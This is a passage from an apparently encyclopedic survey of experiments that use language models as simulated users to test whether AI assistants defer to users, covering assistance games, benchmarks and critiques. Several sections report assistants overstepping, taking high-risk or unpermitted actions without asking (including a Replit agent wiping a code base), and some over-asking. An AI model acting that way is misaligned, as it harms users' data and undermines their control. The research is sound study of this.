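# Language models as simulated users in experiments on AI deference

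## What a deference experiment is and what the simulated user does in it

A deference experiment tests whether an AI assistant that is unsure what its user wants leaves the decision to the user or acts on its own guess. The assistant can defer by asking a question, waiting for approval, or accepting correction or shutdown. In many of these experiments, a second language model plays the user in place of a person. The experimenter gives this simulated user a goal, hides the goal from the assistant, and later judges the assistant's performance against that goal.

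Suppose the simulated user is prompted to want 50 gigabytes freed on a laptop. It doesn't mind losing films and old installers, but it wants to keep every photo. Its first message only asks the assistant to clear some space. The assistant finds that the photo folder is the largest item on the disk. It can ask whether it may delete the photos, and the simulated user will say no. It can delete the folder, after which the user's goal can no longer be met. Or it can move the folder to the bin, report the move, and restore the photos when the user objects. With this last option, the user has to make one correction but doesn't have to answer a question, which is acceptable only because the move can be undone.

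### The assistance game

Researchers describe such situations with a model called an assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a game between a human, here the user, and a robot, here the assistant. The game has a set of states s, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. It starts with a random draw of a goal θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the user sees θ. At every step both players receive the same reward R(s, a; θ), where a is the pair of actions they took, and both try to maximize the expected total reward.

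*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game to conversation. The state combines the outside world (here, the disk) with the messages so far. The reward scores how well the final state serves θ and subtracts penalties when the user has to read questions, write answers or receive the wrong action.

The shared reward gives the assistant a reason to defer, though these definitions don't require it to. The assistant does well only if its actions serve θ, and it learns about θ from the user. Asking a question is worthwhile when the answer would increase the reward from the assistant's next action by more than the reward lost by asking.

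In theory both players choose how to behave, but an experiment usually fixes the user's behaviour as a policy, π(a | s, θ), which gives the probability of each user action a in each state s for each goal θ. The game then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the assistant is the only decision-maker and the user is part of an environment that the assistant can see only in part. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a study of an assistant for building houses in Minecraft, relies on this equivalence and credits it to Shah and colleagues. The best policy for the assistant is a best response to that particular user, and a different user may require a different policy.

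In an invented example, the assistant starts with even odds that the photos matter and updates after each message according to how likely this user was to send it in each case. If the user mentions the photos half the time when they matter and never when they don't, a request that leaves them out lowers the probability that they matter from 1/2 to 1/3. If the user's prompt forbids volunteering details, the same request leaves the probability at 1/2. The assistant should therefore hold different beliefs about these two users, and may have to decide differently about asking, even though the request and the disk are identical.

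### The parts of an experiment

*τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), is a customer-service benchmark whose design several later ones extend. It contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer, following written instructions that the assistant never sees. One customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to be told both amounts. The assistant has a document of company policy and software tools that read and change the company's database. When the simulated customer sends a stop signal, a program compares the final database with the one correct end state and checks that the assistant's messages contained any figures the customer needed. Yao and colleagues report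 pass^k, the probability that an assistant passes the same task in all of k independent trials. GPT-4o, the strongest model in their 2024 tests, passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single trial, but its pass^8 was below 25%. The policy requires the assistant to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. The program does not check this, so an assistant that issues the right refund without permission still passes.

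Other experiments give the simulator different prompts. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench, instruct the model to send one message at a time, to paraphrase its instructions, to treat anything the scenario omits as unknown, and to disclose information progressively, waiting until the assistant asks. This last rule has a large effect on what the experiment measures, because the assistant would have little to ask about if the simulated customer put everything into the first message.

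The simulated user's prompt may include a persona. For a set of phone-support tasks, Barres and colleagues wrote two personas, a patient office administrator with average technical skills and an anxious retired librarian who shares information only when asked. Assistants tended to succeed more often with the administrator. When the user had no persona, assistants did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. A good part of the difficulty came from dealing with the user. When the team removed the user and gave the assistant a written summary of the problem and direct control of the customer's phone, success rates rose by 18 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 25 points for its o4-mini.

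The hidden goal can be a plan with branches. One of the shoppers in τ²-Bench wants to cancel an air purifier if his order has not shipped. If the shop cannot cancel a single item, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only for a refund to a gift card. If that is not possible, he wants to keep everything. An assistant that acts at the first branch without checking can easily do something he does not want. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' household-planning tests, the goal is a set of standing preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. In their question-answering tests, it is one reading of an ambiguous question.

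The rule for ending the conversation determines whether the simulated user can correct the assistant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that earlier work on clarifying questions generally ended the conversation as soon as the assistant gave an answer, so the assistant could defer only by asking. They ran their question-answering task this way and also with a simulated user who either accepts the answer or corrects it, keeping the questions and the users' goals the same. Before asking a question, their assistant, REVOIR, estimates how much the user's reply would improve its result. In a comparison on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when the user could correct it, while every other method needed more. The user's ability to correct the assistant changed how much asking made sense.

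The scorer, unlike the assistant, has access to the hidden goal. In the phone-support tasks, it is a short program that tests, for example, whether the phone has service again. When the correct result is prose, a language model often grades it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had human annotators check both their simulated user and their grader. The annotators agreed on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases and on the quality of an answer in 41 of 57. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call this high agreement, though about a fifth of the first set of verdicts and more than a quarter of the second were in dispute.

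### What experimenters measure

Task success is the share of conversations that end in the right state. Goal satisfaction is finer-grained. In the household tests, it is the fraction of the user's preferences that the final state meets, so a dinner with the right milk but the wrong serving order gets partial credit.

The number of questions an assistant asks is hard to interpret on its own, since an assistant that never asks has the lowest count. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore add up questions and corrections, multiply the sum by a weight α, and subtract the result from the correctness score. An assistant that scores highest when α is zero may fall behind as α rises.

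Speed can mislead in a similar way. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removes a goal or constraint from complete programming tasks, or replaces a precise term with a vague one, and records the turn at which an assistant recovers each missing item. The average turn covers only recovered items. CodeLlama-70B averages 1.6 turns and Claude Opus 4.1 averages 1.9, but CodeLlama recovered 39% of the missing constraints and Claude recovered 93%. *ClarEval* corrects for this with a combined score, in which an item recovered at turn t counts for 1/log₂(t + 1) and an unrecovered item counts for nothing. Claude scores 0.61 and CodeLlama 0.28.

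Testing whether an assistant accepts correction takes more setup, because the simulated user has to object and the scorer has to examine what the assistant does next. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count the corrections and grade the final answer. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an earlier step, whether the assistant submits to oversight at all. It extends the off-switch game, a one-shot model of whether an assistant lets a person shut it down. In the extended model, the assistant either acts or asks, while an overseer either trusts it or checks. An overseer who checks can replace the planned action or shut the assistant down, but only if the assistant chose to ask.

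### Kinds of simulated user

The simplest simulated user is a script. The multi-turn part of ClarEval uses a lookup table that pairs topics the assistant might raise with fixed replies, so no language model plays the user during the test. For example, if the assistant asks about order, the reply is to sort the list descending. Every assistant faces the same user, and a rerun gives the same replies. But the table has no useful reply to a sensible question that its writers didn't foresee.

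A role-playing simulator is a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a user. The simulated customers in τ-bench and τ²-Bench work this way, as does the user in *T1-Bench* (2026), which holds whole conversations about searching, booking and cancelling with no human involved. Such a simulator can respond to questions nobody anticipated, and an experimenter can change its character by editing the prompt. It can also stray from its instructions. Annotators who read the τ²-Bench conversations counted 47 user errors in 100 airline conversations and 20 in 50 shop conversations. Roughly one conversation in eight contained an error that made the task impossible to complete. The phone-support tasks had 8 errors in 50 conversations. Barres and colleagues attribute this lower error rate to the mock phone they gave the simulated customer, which had less room to make things up because its replies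 had to match what the phone showed.

A fine-tuned simulator is a language model that the experimenter has trained further on recorded conversations. As Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, the model receives the conversation so far and a description of the user, and training adjusts its parameters until it assigns high probability to the message the user actually sent. It therefore learns to imitate real users' messages, whereas a role-playing simulator follows a description of how a user should behave. Overman and Bayati also trained the language model that played their overseer, but it is not a fine-tuned simulator in this sense, because they rewarded it for avoiding safety violations at low cost. That training produces a capable partner for the assistant, but there is no particular reason to expect it to resemble a human one.

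### From rule-based simulators to language models

Simulated users are older than language models. In the 2000s, researchers who built dialogue systems for tasks such as booking wrote rule-based users to train and test those systems. Yao and colleagues cite a 2007 simulator by Schatzmann and colleagues that followed an agenda and was used to train dialogue systems by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Researchers could also recruit people through crowdsourcing platforms or test on recorded conversations. Recordings are of limited use for studying deference because they don't show how a person would have answered a question that nobody asked.

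Language models have made simulated users much less work to build. Ni and colleagues note that earlier simulators for recommender systems needed large amounts of user data and suited only one form of recommendation, while a prompt can now produce a user for almost any task. Early work with these simulated users mostly tried to show that they were lifelike. τ-bench, which first circulated in 2024, used them to measure how reliable an assistant is. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) expands the design from 28 tools and two domains to 173 tools and ten domains. It also gives its simulated customers emotions and lets some conversations run to 164 turns.

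Research on assistance games developed separately for most of this period. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier studies used small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer, and some used planning algorithms as the simulated humans. When a language model plays the user, θ can be a paragraph of ordinary prose, as it is in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' work.

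## The case for simulated users: known goals and repeatable trials

When a real person uses an assistant, the experimenter has no full record of what that person wanted. The experimenter can ask afterwards, but people sometimes settle their preferences only once they see a result. A simulated user's goal is recorded before the conversation begins, so the experimenter can compare it with each of the assistant's decisions to ask the user or act without asking.

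*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents ReqClarifyBench, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant finds out what software a user wants before anyone writes the code. Each of its 341 tasks pairs a request of about 13 tokens (words or parts of words) with a hidden document that contains 193 separate requirements on average. Because the researchers know the requirements in advance, they can count how many each question uncovers and mark each one as covered, omitted or violated in the assistant's final specification. Only 20% of the questions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol uncovered a requirement, the lowest share of six models, yet its specifications matched the hidden list best, scoring 0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share, 33%, and scored 0.36.

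A simulated user can also go through the same conversation twice. A person remembers the questions they have answered, and a second person differs from the first in many ways. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs each task under three conditions: with the original instruction, with a flawed instruction and no chance to ask, and with the same flawed instruction and permission to ask. The difference in success rate between the last two conditions gives the effect of permission to ask. When an instruction for an operating system or database lacked a value or gave a bad one, permission to ask raised success by 12 to 24 percentage points across seven models. On tasks that used web services, it lowered success. Bao and colleagues attribute part of that drop to assistants that stopped formatting their software commands correctly once they switched to conversation.

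Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) control the comparison more tightly in *ASPI*, a security benchmark. They let the assistant work until it asks its question, then copy the whole conversation and the state of its software environment. They continue each copy with a different reply, so everything before the reply is identical. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the continuations also vary by chance, and the experimenter needs many pairs of runs to measure the reply's effect.

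Researchers can afford many runs when they don't have to recruit or pay participants. Chen and colleagues tested six assistants with three kinds of simulated user on 341 tasks, which produced more than 6,000 conversations of up to 20 rounds each. They justify the simulator as a way to run "large-scale reproducible experiments with substantially lower effort and time costs". By comparison, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues recruited nine people to check their simulated user, and these people gave 160 verdicts in total.

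Simulated users also protect real people from assistants that have not yet learned when to stop. In Bao and colleagues' operating-system and database tasks, some instructions rested on a false assumption or lacked a critical value. In over 70% of the risky cases of these two kinds, the assistants took a high-risk action without first asking an effective question. The systems were test environments, so nobody lost any data. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a real incident from 2025, in which a Replit coding agent wiped a company's code base. Training with real users would expose them to more of these mistakes, because an assistant that learns from its own conversations has many bad ones first. This risk is a good reason to use simulated users before real ones, but not a reason to leave real users out.

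### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiment with REVOIR uses most of these advantages. REVOIR is a procedure that runs on top of an existing language model and needs no training. One test question was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The user has one version in mind, which could be the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or one of several television versions.

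In theory, the assistant should hold a probability b(θ) for every possible goal and update it after each message by Bayes' rule:

b_t(θ) ∝ b_{t−1}(θ) · π_user(a_t | s_{t−1}, θ)

The new probability of a goal is proportional to its old probability times the chance that a user with that goal would have sent the latest message. Nobody can list every goal that ordinary prose can express, so REVOIR keeps a short list of hypotheses θ¹, …, θᴺ with weights w¹, …, wᴺ. For the ambiguous questions, the language model proposes five readings of the question (N = 5) and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation so far. REVOIR then scales the ratings to add up to one.

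REVOIR estimates the value of acting now by drafting an answer, scoring it from 0 to 1 against each hypothesis, and taking the weighted average of the scores, Σ wⁿ · Ĝ(answer, θⁿ). If the answer ends the conversation, V_act is this average minus a penalty for reading the answer.

To value a question, REVOIR plays the conversation forward. For each hypothesis, the language model takes the part of a user with that goal and writes a reply. REVOIR updates its weights as if the reply had arrived, drafts a new answer and scores that. The average over hypotheses is the value of information, VoI, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define as the expected reward after the reply. Subtracting the costs of the messages gives

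V_ask = E[VoI − C(question) − C(reply)].

A message has no penalty if it stays within a word budget. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the budget. In the main runs, the budget is 100 words for each assistant message and 50 for each user message. REVOIR drafts five questions, selects the best, and sends it only if V_ask is greater than V_act.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that REVOIR gives the 1947 film a weight of 0.6 and the 1994 remake 0.4. Naming only the 1947 actor scores 1 if the user meant the 1947 film and 0 if they meant the remake, so acting without asking is worth 0.6. If the reply to "Which version?" would identify the film, the answer that follows is worth 1. A question this short carries no penalty, so V_ask is 1, which is more than 0.6, and REVOIR asks. A rambling question of 150 words would carry a penalty of 0.5, lowering V_ask to 0.5, and REVOIR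 would answer without asking.

If the user can correct a wrong answer, V_act also includes the chance of a correction times the net reward expected after it. REVOIR estimates that chance as one minus its largest weight, which here gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Acting is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, the same as asking. REVOIR asks only if V_ask is strictly greater than V_act, so it answers and lets the user object.

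Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove that, before costs, a reply can never lower the expected reward of an assistant that picks the best action from a fixed set. For any one action, the expected reward is a linear function of the assistant's beliefs. The best action's expected reward is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. By Jensen's inequality, its average over the possible replies is at least its value at the current belief. The proof assumes that replies arrive with the probabilities the assistant's model of the user predicts, so the guarantee doesn't cover users who answer differently.

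An experiment would therefore overstate how well REVOIR works if the simulated user were a copy of the user REVOIR imagines. On the question task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues separate the two by using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, while REVOIR forecasts replies with whatever model it runs on, such as Llama-3.1-70B, and with a different prompt. The two share only the prompt for writing corrections. The separation is much weaker on the household task, where the same Llama-3.1-70B model plays both users from nearly identical prompts. REVOIR still has to discover the simulated user's preferences, but that user talks much like the imagined one.

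### Results on ambiguous questions

The question task has 380 test cases, and a language model grades each final answer from 0 to 1. With the small Llama-3.1-8B model, an assistant that answered without asking scored 0.495, and an assistant that had seen the reference answer and paraphrased it scored 0.619. Clarification could therefore raise the score by about 0.12.

REVOIR scored 0.553 for correctness and asked 5.6 questions per conversation. A variant that valued questions by how much they reduced its uncertainty asked up to nine and never scored above 0.54. It keeps asking as long as a reply would narrow down the user's meaning, even if its final answer would stay the same. REVOIR's lead over an ordinary assistant that wrote a line of reasoning before each move was small, since that assistant scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions. The ordinary assistant scored higher than REVOIR, at 0.564,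 when it drew 20 samples, took a majority vote on whether to ask and chose the best sample, but this used more than three times as much text as the most text-heavy REVOIR setting.

The effect of letting the user correct REVOIR depended on the word budget. The combined number of questions and corrections per conversation fell from 5.6 to about 3.9 with the largest budget, but rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, with the smallest.

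Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran the ordinary reasoning assistant on GPT-5.4-mini at five settings of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. The simulated user and the test questions were the same at every setting, so the user is unlikely to explain the drop in questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use most of the extra reasoning to compose a better answer and little of it to consider whether a question would help. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. All three are the small, cheap models in their families, so larger models may behave differently.

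Knowing the user's goal does not guarantee a sensible score. With some reasoning effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite outscored every method that could ask questions, even though it asked none. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the story and added a fifth in brackets. The grader did not deduct points for length or for answering interpretations the user did not have in mind, so an assistant could score well by covering every interpretation. Some users would be happy with such a list and others would find it tiresome, but the experimenter's grading rules favoured it.

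### Results on household tasks

The household task comes from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025). An assistant prepares breakfast in a text simulation with more than 230 objects, for a user whose preferences it doesn't know. A program then checks which preferences the result satisfies, so no language model is needed to judge the final score. Patel and colleagues also trained an assistant for this task with a method they call Reflection-DPO. A "student" model learns to copy the actions of a "teacher" that knows the preferences, and to ask a question when the reply would help it predict what the teacher would do. With users it had not met in training, the student scored 6.1 percentage points higher than an untrained assistant that reasoned step by step.

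Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compare REVOIR with Patel and colleagues' published results. The comparison uses 16 simulated users and eight breakfast tasks, and four of the users are new in each round of testing.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
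| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Teacher that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With example profiles in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with roughly 44% for the fine-tuned assistant, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It did this even though it had to finish asking before it began to cook, while the others could ask along the way. It also beat the assistant that asked 22 questions. Patel and colleagues had already found that assistants often fail to act on preferences the user has told them, so an assistant must also use the answers it collects.

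REVOIR's lead depended at least as much on how it represented uncertainty as on its rule for deciding whether to ask or act. The version in the table assigned a separate probability to each of 16 possible preferences, such as butter over oil. Another version used the same rule, but each of its hypotheses was a complete profile of the user. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, about the same as an ordinary assistant.

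### How researchers check a simulated user

All these results depend on the simulated user behaving as intended, and researchers usually report a check that it does. Sehwag and colleagues create ambiguity by deleting one detail from a complete task. For example, a request for the time of the next yoga class becomes a request for the time of the next class. When the assistant asks which class, the simulator receives the original task, the shortened one, the missing detail and the question, and an instruction to supply only what is missing. Its reply might be "My Yoga Class." Three raters judged whether each of 200 such replies addressed the question and gave the missing detail. They found more than 99% of the replies reliable and agreed almost perfectly with one another.

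Given that result, if the assistant looks up the wrong class, the experimenter can be fairly sure that the user didn't mislead it. The user's task is also fairly easy for a language model that has the right reply in its prompt.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set their simulated user a harder test. Their annotators read finished conversations, took the part of the person who had asked the question, and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. As already noted, they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. The breakdown is more informative than the total:

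| | Simulated user satisfied | Simulated user not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Person satisfied | 64 | 10 |
| Person not satisfied | 7 | 8 |

People nearly always accepted the answers that the simulated user accepted, but they rejected only 8 of the 18 that it rejected. People were satisfied so often that a simulated user that accepted everything would have matched them in 74 cases, two more than the actual simulator did. The total number of matches is therefore weak evidence of whether the simulator objects when a person would, which the experiments with corrections depend on.

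The same annotators compared pairs of answers to check the automatic grader. The 57 comparisons already reported leave out 39 pairs, about two in five of the total, that the annotators called equally good. When people do prefer one answer, the grader usually matches their choice. Small differences in average score, such as the 0.012 between REVOIR and the ordinary assistant, may be hard for a user to notice.

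Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an "inattentive" simulated user, whose reply to each question had a 20% chance of being a brush-off such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's internal model did not account for these replies. With both Llama models, REVOIR still had the highest correctness when its answer was final. When the user could make corrections, it came within 0.004 of the uncertainty-reducing variant on the smaller model, with about half as many questions. Further runs on the smaller model raised the share of brush-offs to as much as 90%. REVOIR and the variant held up, while the ordinary reasoning assistants got worse. The test shows that REVOIR can cope with a user who withholds information, but it doesn't cover false information, since brush-offs contain nothing misleading.

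### Personas

Personas let researchers test an assistant on several kinds of user without recruiting any. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses six personas, based on how complete, truthful, consistent, cooperative and specific a user's replies are. It continues each of 1,020 ambiguous requests once with each persona, giving 6,120 short conversations. Each turn has a reference decision, either to ask a clarifying question or to answer, and an assistant's accuracy is the share of turns on which it makes that decision.

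In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a user wants a plan for a three-day trip and the assistant asks about destination, dates, budget and activities. The table summarizes each persona's reply and gives the decision that usually counts as correct after that reply, along with two assistants' accuracy with that persona.

| Persona | Gist of the reply | Usual right decision | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
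|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Kyoto, 12–14 March, $800, temples | Answer | 36.8% | 96.6% |
| Partial-vague | Somewhere in Japan, early spring | Ask | 94.8% | 36.5% |
| Off-focus | Is Japan safe at the moment? | Ask | 96.1% | 60.3% |
| Contradictory | Keep it cheap; no, make it fancy | Ask | 91.9% | 42.4% |
| Factually wrong | Kyoto, close to the Eiffel Tower | Ask | 93.7% | 38.8% |
| Refusal | Anything is fine, just plan it | Answer | 35.6% | 72.9% |

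Claude asks too many questions, while Qwen asks too few. Claude's average score is higher, 74.8% against 57.9%, but the average weights all six personas equally, and for four of them the right choice is to ask another question. If 80% of users were precise and the other personas shared the rest equally, the same figures would give Qwen about 87% and Claude about 46%. Which assistant defers better therefore depends on how common each kind of user is, and the benchmark provides no evidence about that. Luo and colleagues themselves describe the difficult behaviours as abstracted templates that do not reflect real individuals.

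Bao and colleagues instead took five personas from a psychological classification of how people make decisions. Meta's Llama-4 completed 68% of tasks with the spontaneous persona and 42% with the avoidant one, which hesitates to give details.

Chen and colleagues started from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding assistants, with users classified by type. They adopted the Expert Nitpicker, who gives detailed and stable answers, the Vague Requester, who leaves much unsaid, and the Mind Changer, who revises the requirements. These three types account for about 80% of the collection, which is some evidence that such users are common. Across the six assistants, 45% of questions to the Expert Nitpicker uncovered a requirement, compared with 18% for the Vague Requester and 21% for the Mind Changer. GPT-5.6-Sol typically stopped after two or three rounds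 with the Expert Nitpicker but went on for 14 or 15 with the Vague Requester.

To check the personas, two annotators read 180 conversations without knowing which persona the simulator had played, and they named the right one 95.8% of the time. The simulated users are clearly distinct and match their labels. It is less certain that they resemble the real developers those labels describe, because an exaggerated persona would be even easier to recognize than an accurate one.

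### A correct answer and a humanlike answer

A reply is correct if it fits the hidden goal θ. It is humanlike if a person with that goal would be likely to send it at that point in the conversation. In the notation of the assistance game, a simulated user is always correct if π(a | s, θ) gives positive probability only to replies that fit θ. To be humanlike, it has to send each kind of reply about as often as real users do, including incomplete, evasive or wrong ones.

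In the yoga example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70 people in 100 would say "yoga" when the assistant asks which class they mean, 20 would say "the one on Thursday", and 10 would tell it to look in their calendar. A simulator that always says "yoga" would pass Sehwag and colleagues' check every time, even though 30 of the 100 people would answer differently. It would also make asking look more useful than it is, because every question would get the missing detail, and an assistant tuned on that simulator would never encounter the other two kinds of answer.

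In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' study, six of the answers that only the simulated user rejected looked satisfactory but conflicted with the hidden goal. The simulator was right to reject them, while the annotators who accepted them had read the same goal but behaved as users do when an answer looks good enough. The simulator's strictness is useful for scoring final answers but introduces error when predicting how often users will correct an assistant.

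To show that a simulated user is humanlike, an experimenter would have to give people the same goals, let them reply to the same questions in their own words, and compare how often people and the simulated user give each kind of reply. The raters and annotators in these checks mostly judged text that a model had written. They gave their own reaction as users only when they said whether an answer would have satisfied them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call evaluation with real users, "and their idiosyncrasies", an important next step before REVOIR is deployed.

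## The case against, and the proposal to build simulators from human records

Critics of simulated users begin by distinguishing correct replies from humanlike ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that an assistant's success with a simulator shows only that it can handle that simulator.

The ranking of assistants can reverse when the mix of users changes, as it would for Claude and Qwen in ClarifyMT-Bench if most users were precise. Trusting only the ranking, and not the scores themselves, may therefore not be enough to defend the use of simulated users.

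### Predictable partners and shared readings

The danger is greater when the simulator is also used to train the assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that role-playing simulators are so predictable that an assistant may learn their patterns instead of how to deal with people.

Suppose an assistant has to free up space on a laptop, and there is an even chance that the user wants to keep the photos on it. If the simulated user always mentions the photos in its first message when it wants to keep them, the assistant learns to delete them without asking whenever that message doesn't mention them. With this user, it is never wrong. But suppose real users who want to keep their photos mention them only half the time. Then a third of the real users who don't mention the photos want to keep them,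 and the assistant deletes them anyway. More training with the same simulated user would not correct this, because deleting the photos was the best response to that user. A test with a second simulator would expose the problem only if its simulated users sometimes wanted to keep the photos but didn't mention them.

A related worry is that an assistant and a simulated user from the same model family may misread a request in the same way. If a user asks an assistant to delete "the old drafts" of a report, both models might take this to mean drafts more than a year old, while many people would mean every draft but the last. The simulated user would approve the deletion, and the assistant would seem to have had no need to ask. The household test of REVOIR is open to this objection because one Llama model played both parts. However, there is little direct evidence that using related models inflates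 results. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, suggest that results may be more stable when the two models are closely aligned, but this does not mean the results are inflated.

### Users who change with the assistant

The case for simulated users relies on repeating a trial with the same user and a different assistant. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that the user may change along with the assistant. A language model uses the whole conversation, including the assistant's messages, to fill in whatever its prompt leaves open. In their example, two health coaches each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the model may start to play a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, and the model may play someone less active. If the less active man reports being more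 satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may be easier to please.

Let L be the attributes in the prompt, X the user's full set of attributes, and A the assistant the user meets, either 0 or 1. In a randomized trial with people, the assistant cannot change who the participants were beforehand, so P(X | A = 1, L) = P(X | A = 0, L). In a simulation the two distributions can differ, and the measured effect then reflects a change of user as well as a change of assistant. Lin and colleagues call this user drift. They detect it by asking the simulated users about traits that no assistant could alter, such as race, and checking whether the answers differ between conditions. They found evidence of drift in several major model families. Adding attributes to the persona can substantially reduce the bias if those attributes are relevant to the comparison, but less relevant ones sometimes make it worse.

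In a deference experiment, the prompt states the user's hidden goal, which should help keep it steady, but the prompt often leaves out the user's patience and expertise. An assistant that asks precise technical questions may therefore get a more expert simulated user than its rival does, and its questions will look more useful than they would be to a beginner.

### Goals that form during the conversation

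An experimenter who writes down the user's goal in advance also assumes that the user has one. Chen and colleagues' simulated user answers questions from a finished requirements document. Few people who ask for software in a dozen words have worked out their requirements that fully.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), who developed the DiscoverLLM training method, describe a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The draft feels wrong, but the user can't say why. When the assistant asks what tone they want, they can only reply that it should be different. The next draft is too emotional and the one after too distant. The user realizes only after several more turns that the essay should be emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

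To model this, Kim and colleagues replace the fixed goal with a growing set of requirements. I_t is the set that the user has formed by turn t, and R(I_t) contains more specific requirements that the user would adopt if the assistant brought them up. After each reply from the assistant,

I_{t+1} = I_t ∪ {requirements in R(I_t) that the reply asks about directly or satisfies in a draft}.

The user can express only what is already in I_t. Someone who knows only that they want a poem about a pet can't answer "What type of pet?", but may recognize that they want a cat when they see one in a draft. Near matches also help the user work out what they want, though more slowly.

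This changes what counts as good deference. If the user would say "not sure" no matter what they later turn out to want, the assistant learns nothing by asking and wastes a turn. Showing the user a rough draft may be a better way to find out what they want, even though an experiment with fixed goals might score it as acting without asking.

Kim and colleagues saw this pattern when they told two ordinary assistants to help users discover what they wanted. Llama-3.1-8B mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. On two kinds of writing task and a drawing task, these users discovered fewer of their requirements than they did without the instruction. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and its users discovered more on both writing tasks and the same number on the drawing task. CollabLLM, which other researchers had trained with simulated users whose goals were fully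 formed, also asked mainly clarifying questions. It did worse on all three tasks than the Llama model it was built from. Kim and colleagues designed their simulated user so that vague questions would fail, so these results indicate what would happen with people who respond that way, but not how common such people are.

The simulator built by Kim and colleagues also keeps part of the assumption they criticize. The experimenter writes out the full tree of possible requirements before the conversation, and the simulated user merely lacks access to most of it. Once the user forms a requirement, they never drop it or go back to try another branch. Kim and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications. A real user might abandon an idea, or acquire one only because the assistant suggested it.

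*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) changes the assistance game, which one of its co-authors, Hadfield-Menell, helped to define. In its open-universe assistance game, a set of goals {θ_t^i} replaces the single θ, and both the number of goals and their content can change from turn to turn. The reward is the number of currently active goals that the assistant has satisfied. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, add "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question, and later name particular brands. An assistant that stopped updating its estimate of the goal after the first message would fill the cart with the wrong items, but a scorer that used only that message would give it full marks.

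From the transcript alone, we can't tell whether the shopper had wanted to avoid dairy all along or decided to when asked. If the wish was already there, an ordinary assistance game can represent it as a part of θ that the shopper hadn't mentioned. The new model is needed if the wish is new, because then the assistant could not have learned it by asking earlier. Ma and colleagues still tested their own assistant on simulated people with written profiles, which shows that building a user whose goal changes is much harder than defining such a goal.

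The objection doesn't apply to every experiment. Many people who contact customer service already know what they want, like the τ-bench customer who wants to return a water bottle. The objection is strongest for writing, design and planning, where people often work out what they want by looking at attempts.

### Simulators built from human records

A third group of researchers accepts much of this criticism but blames the practice of prompting an assistant to play a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, point out that developers train assistants to write complete, well-organized and unambiguous messages, whereas real users make little effort, phrase things oddly and add details as they go. A user also leads the conversation and has to be somewhat stubborn about what they want, while an assistant should adapt. If a simulated user drops its own request because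 the assistant suggests something else, an assistant that oversteps will appear to have the user's consent.

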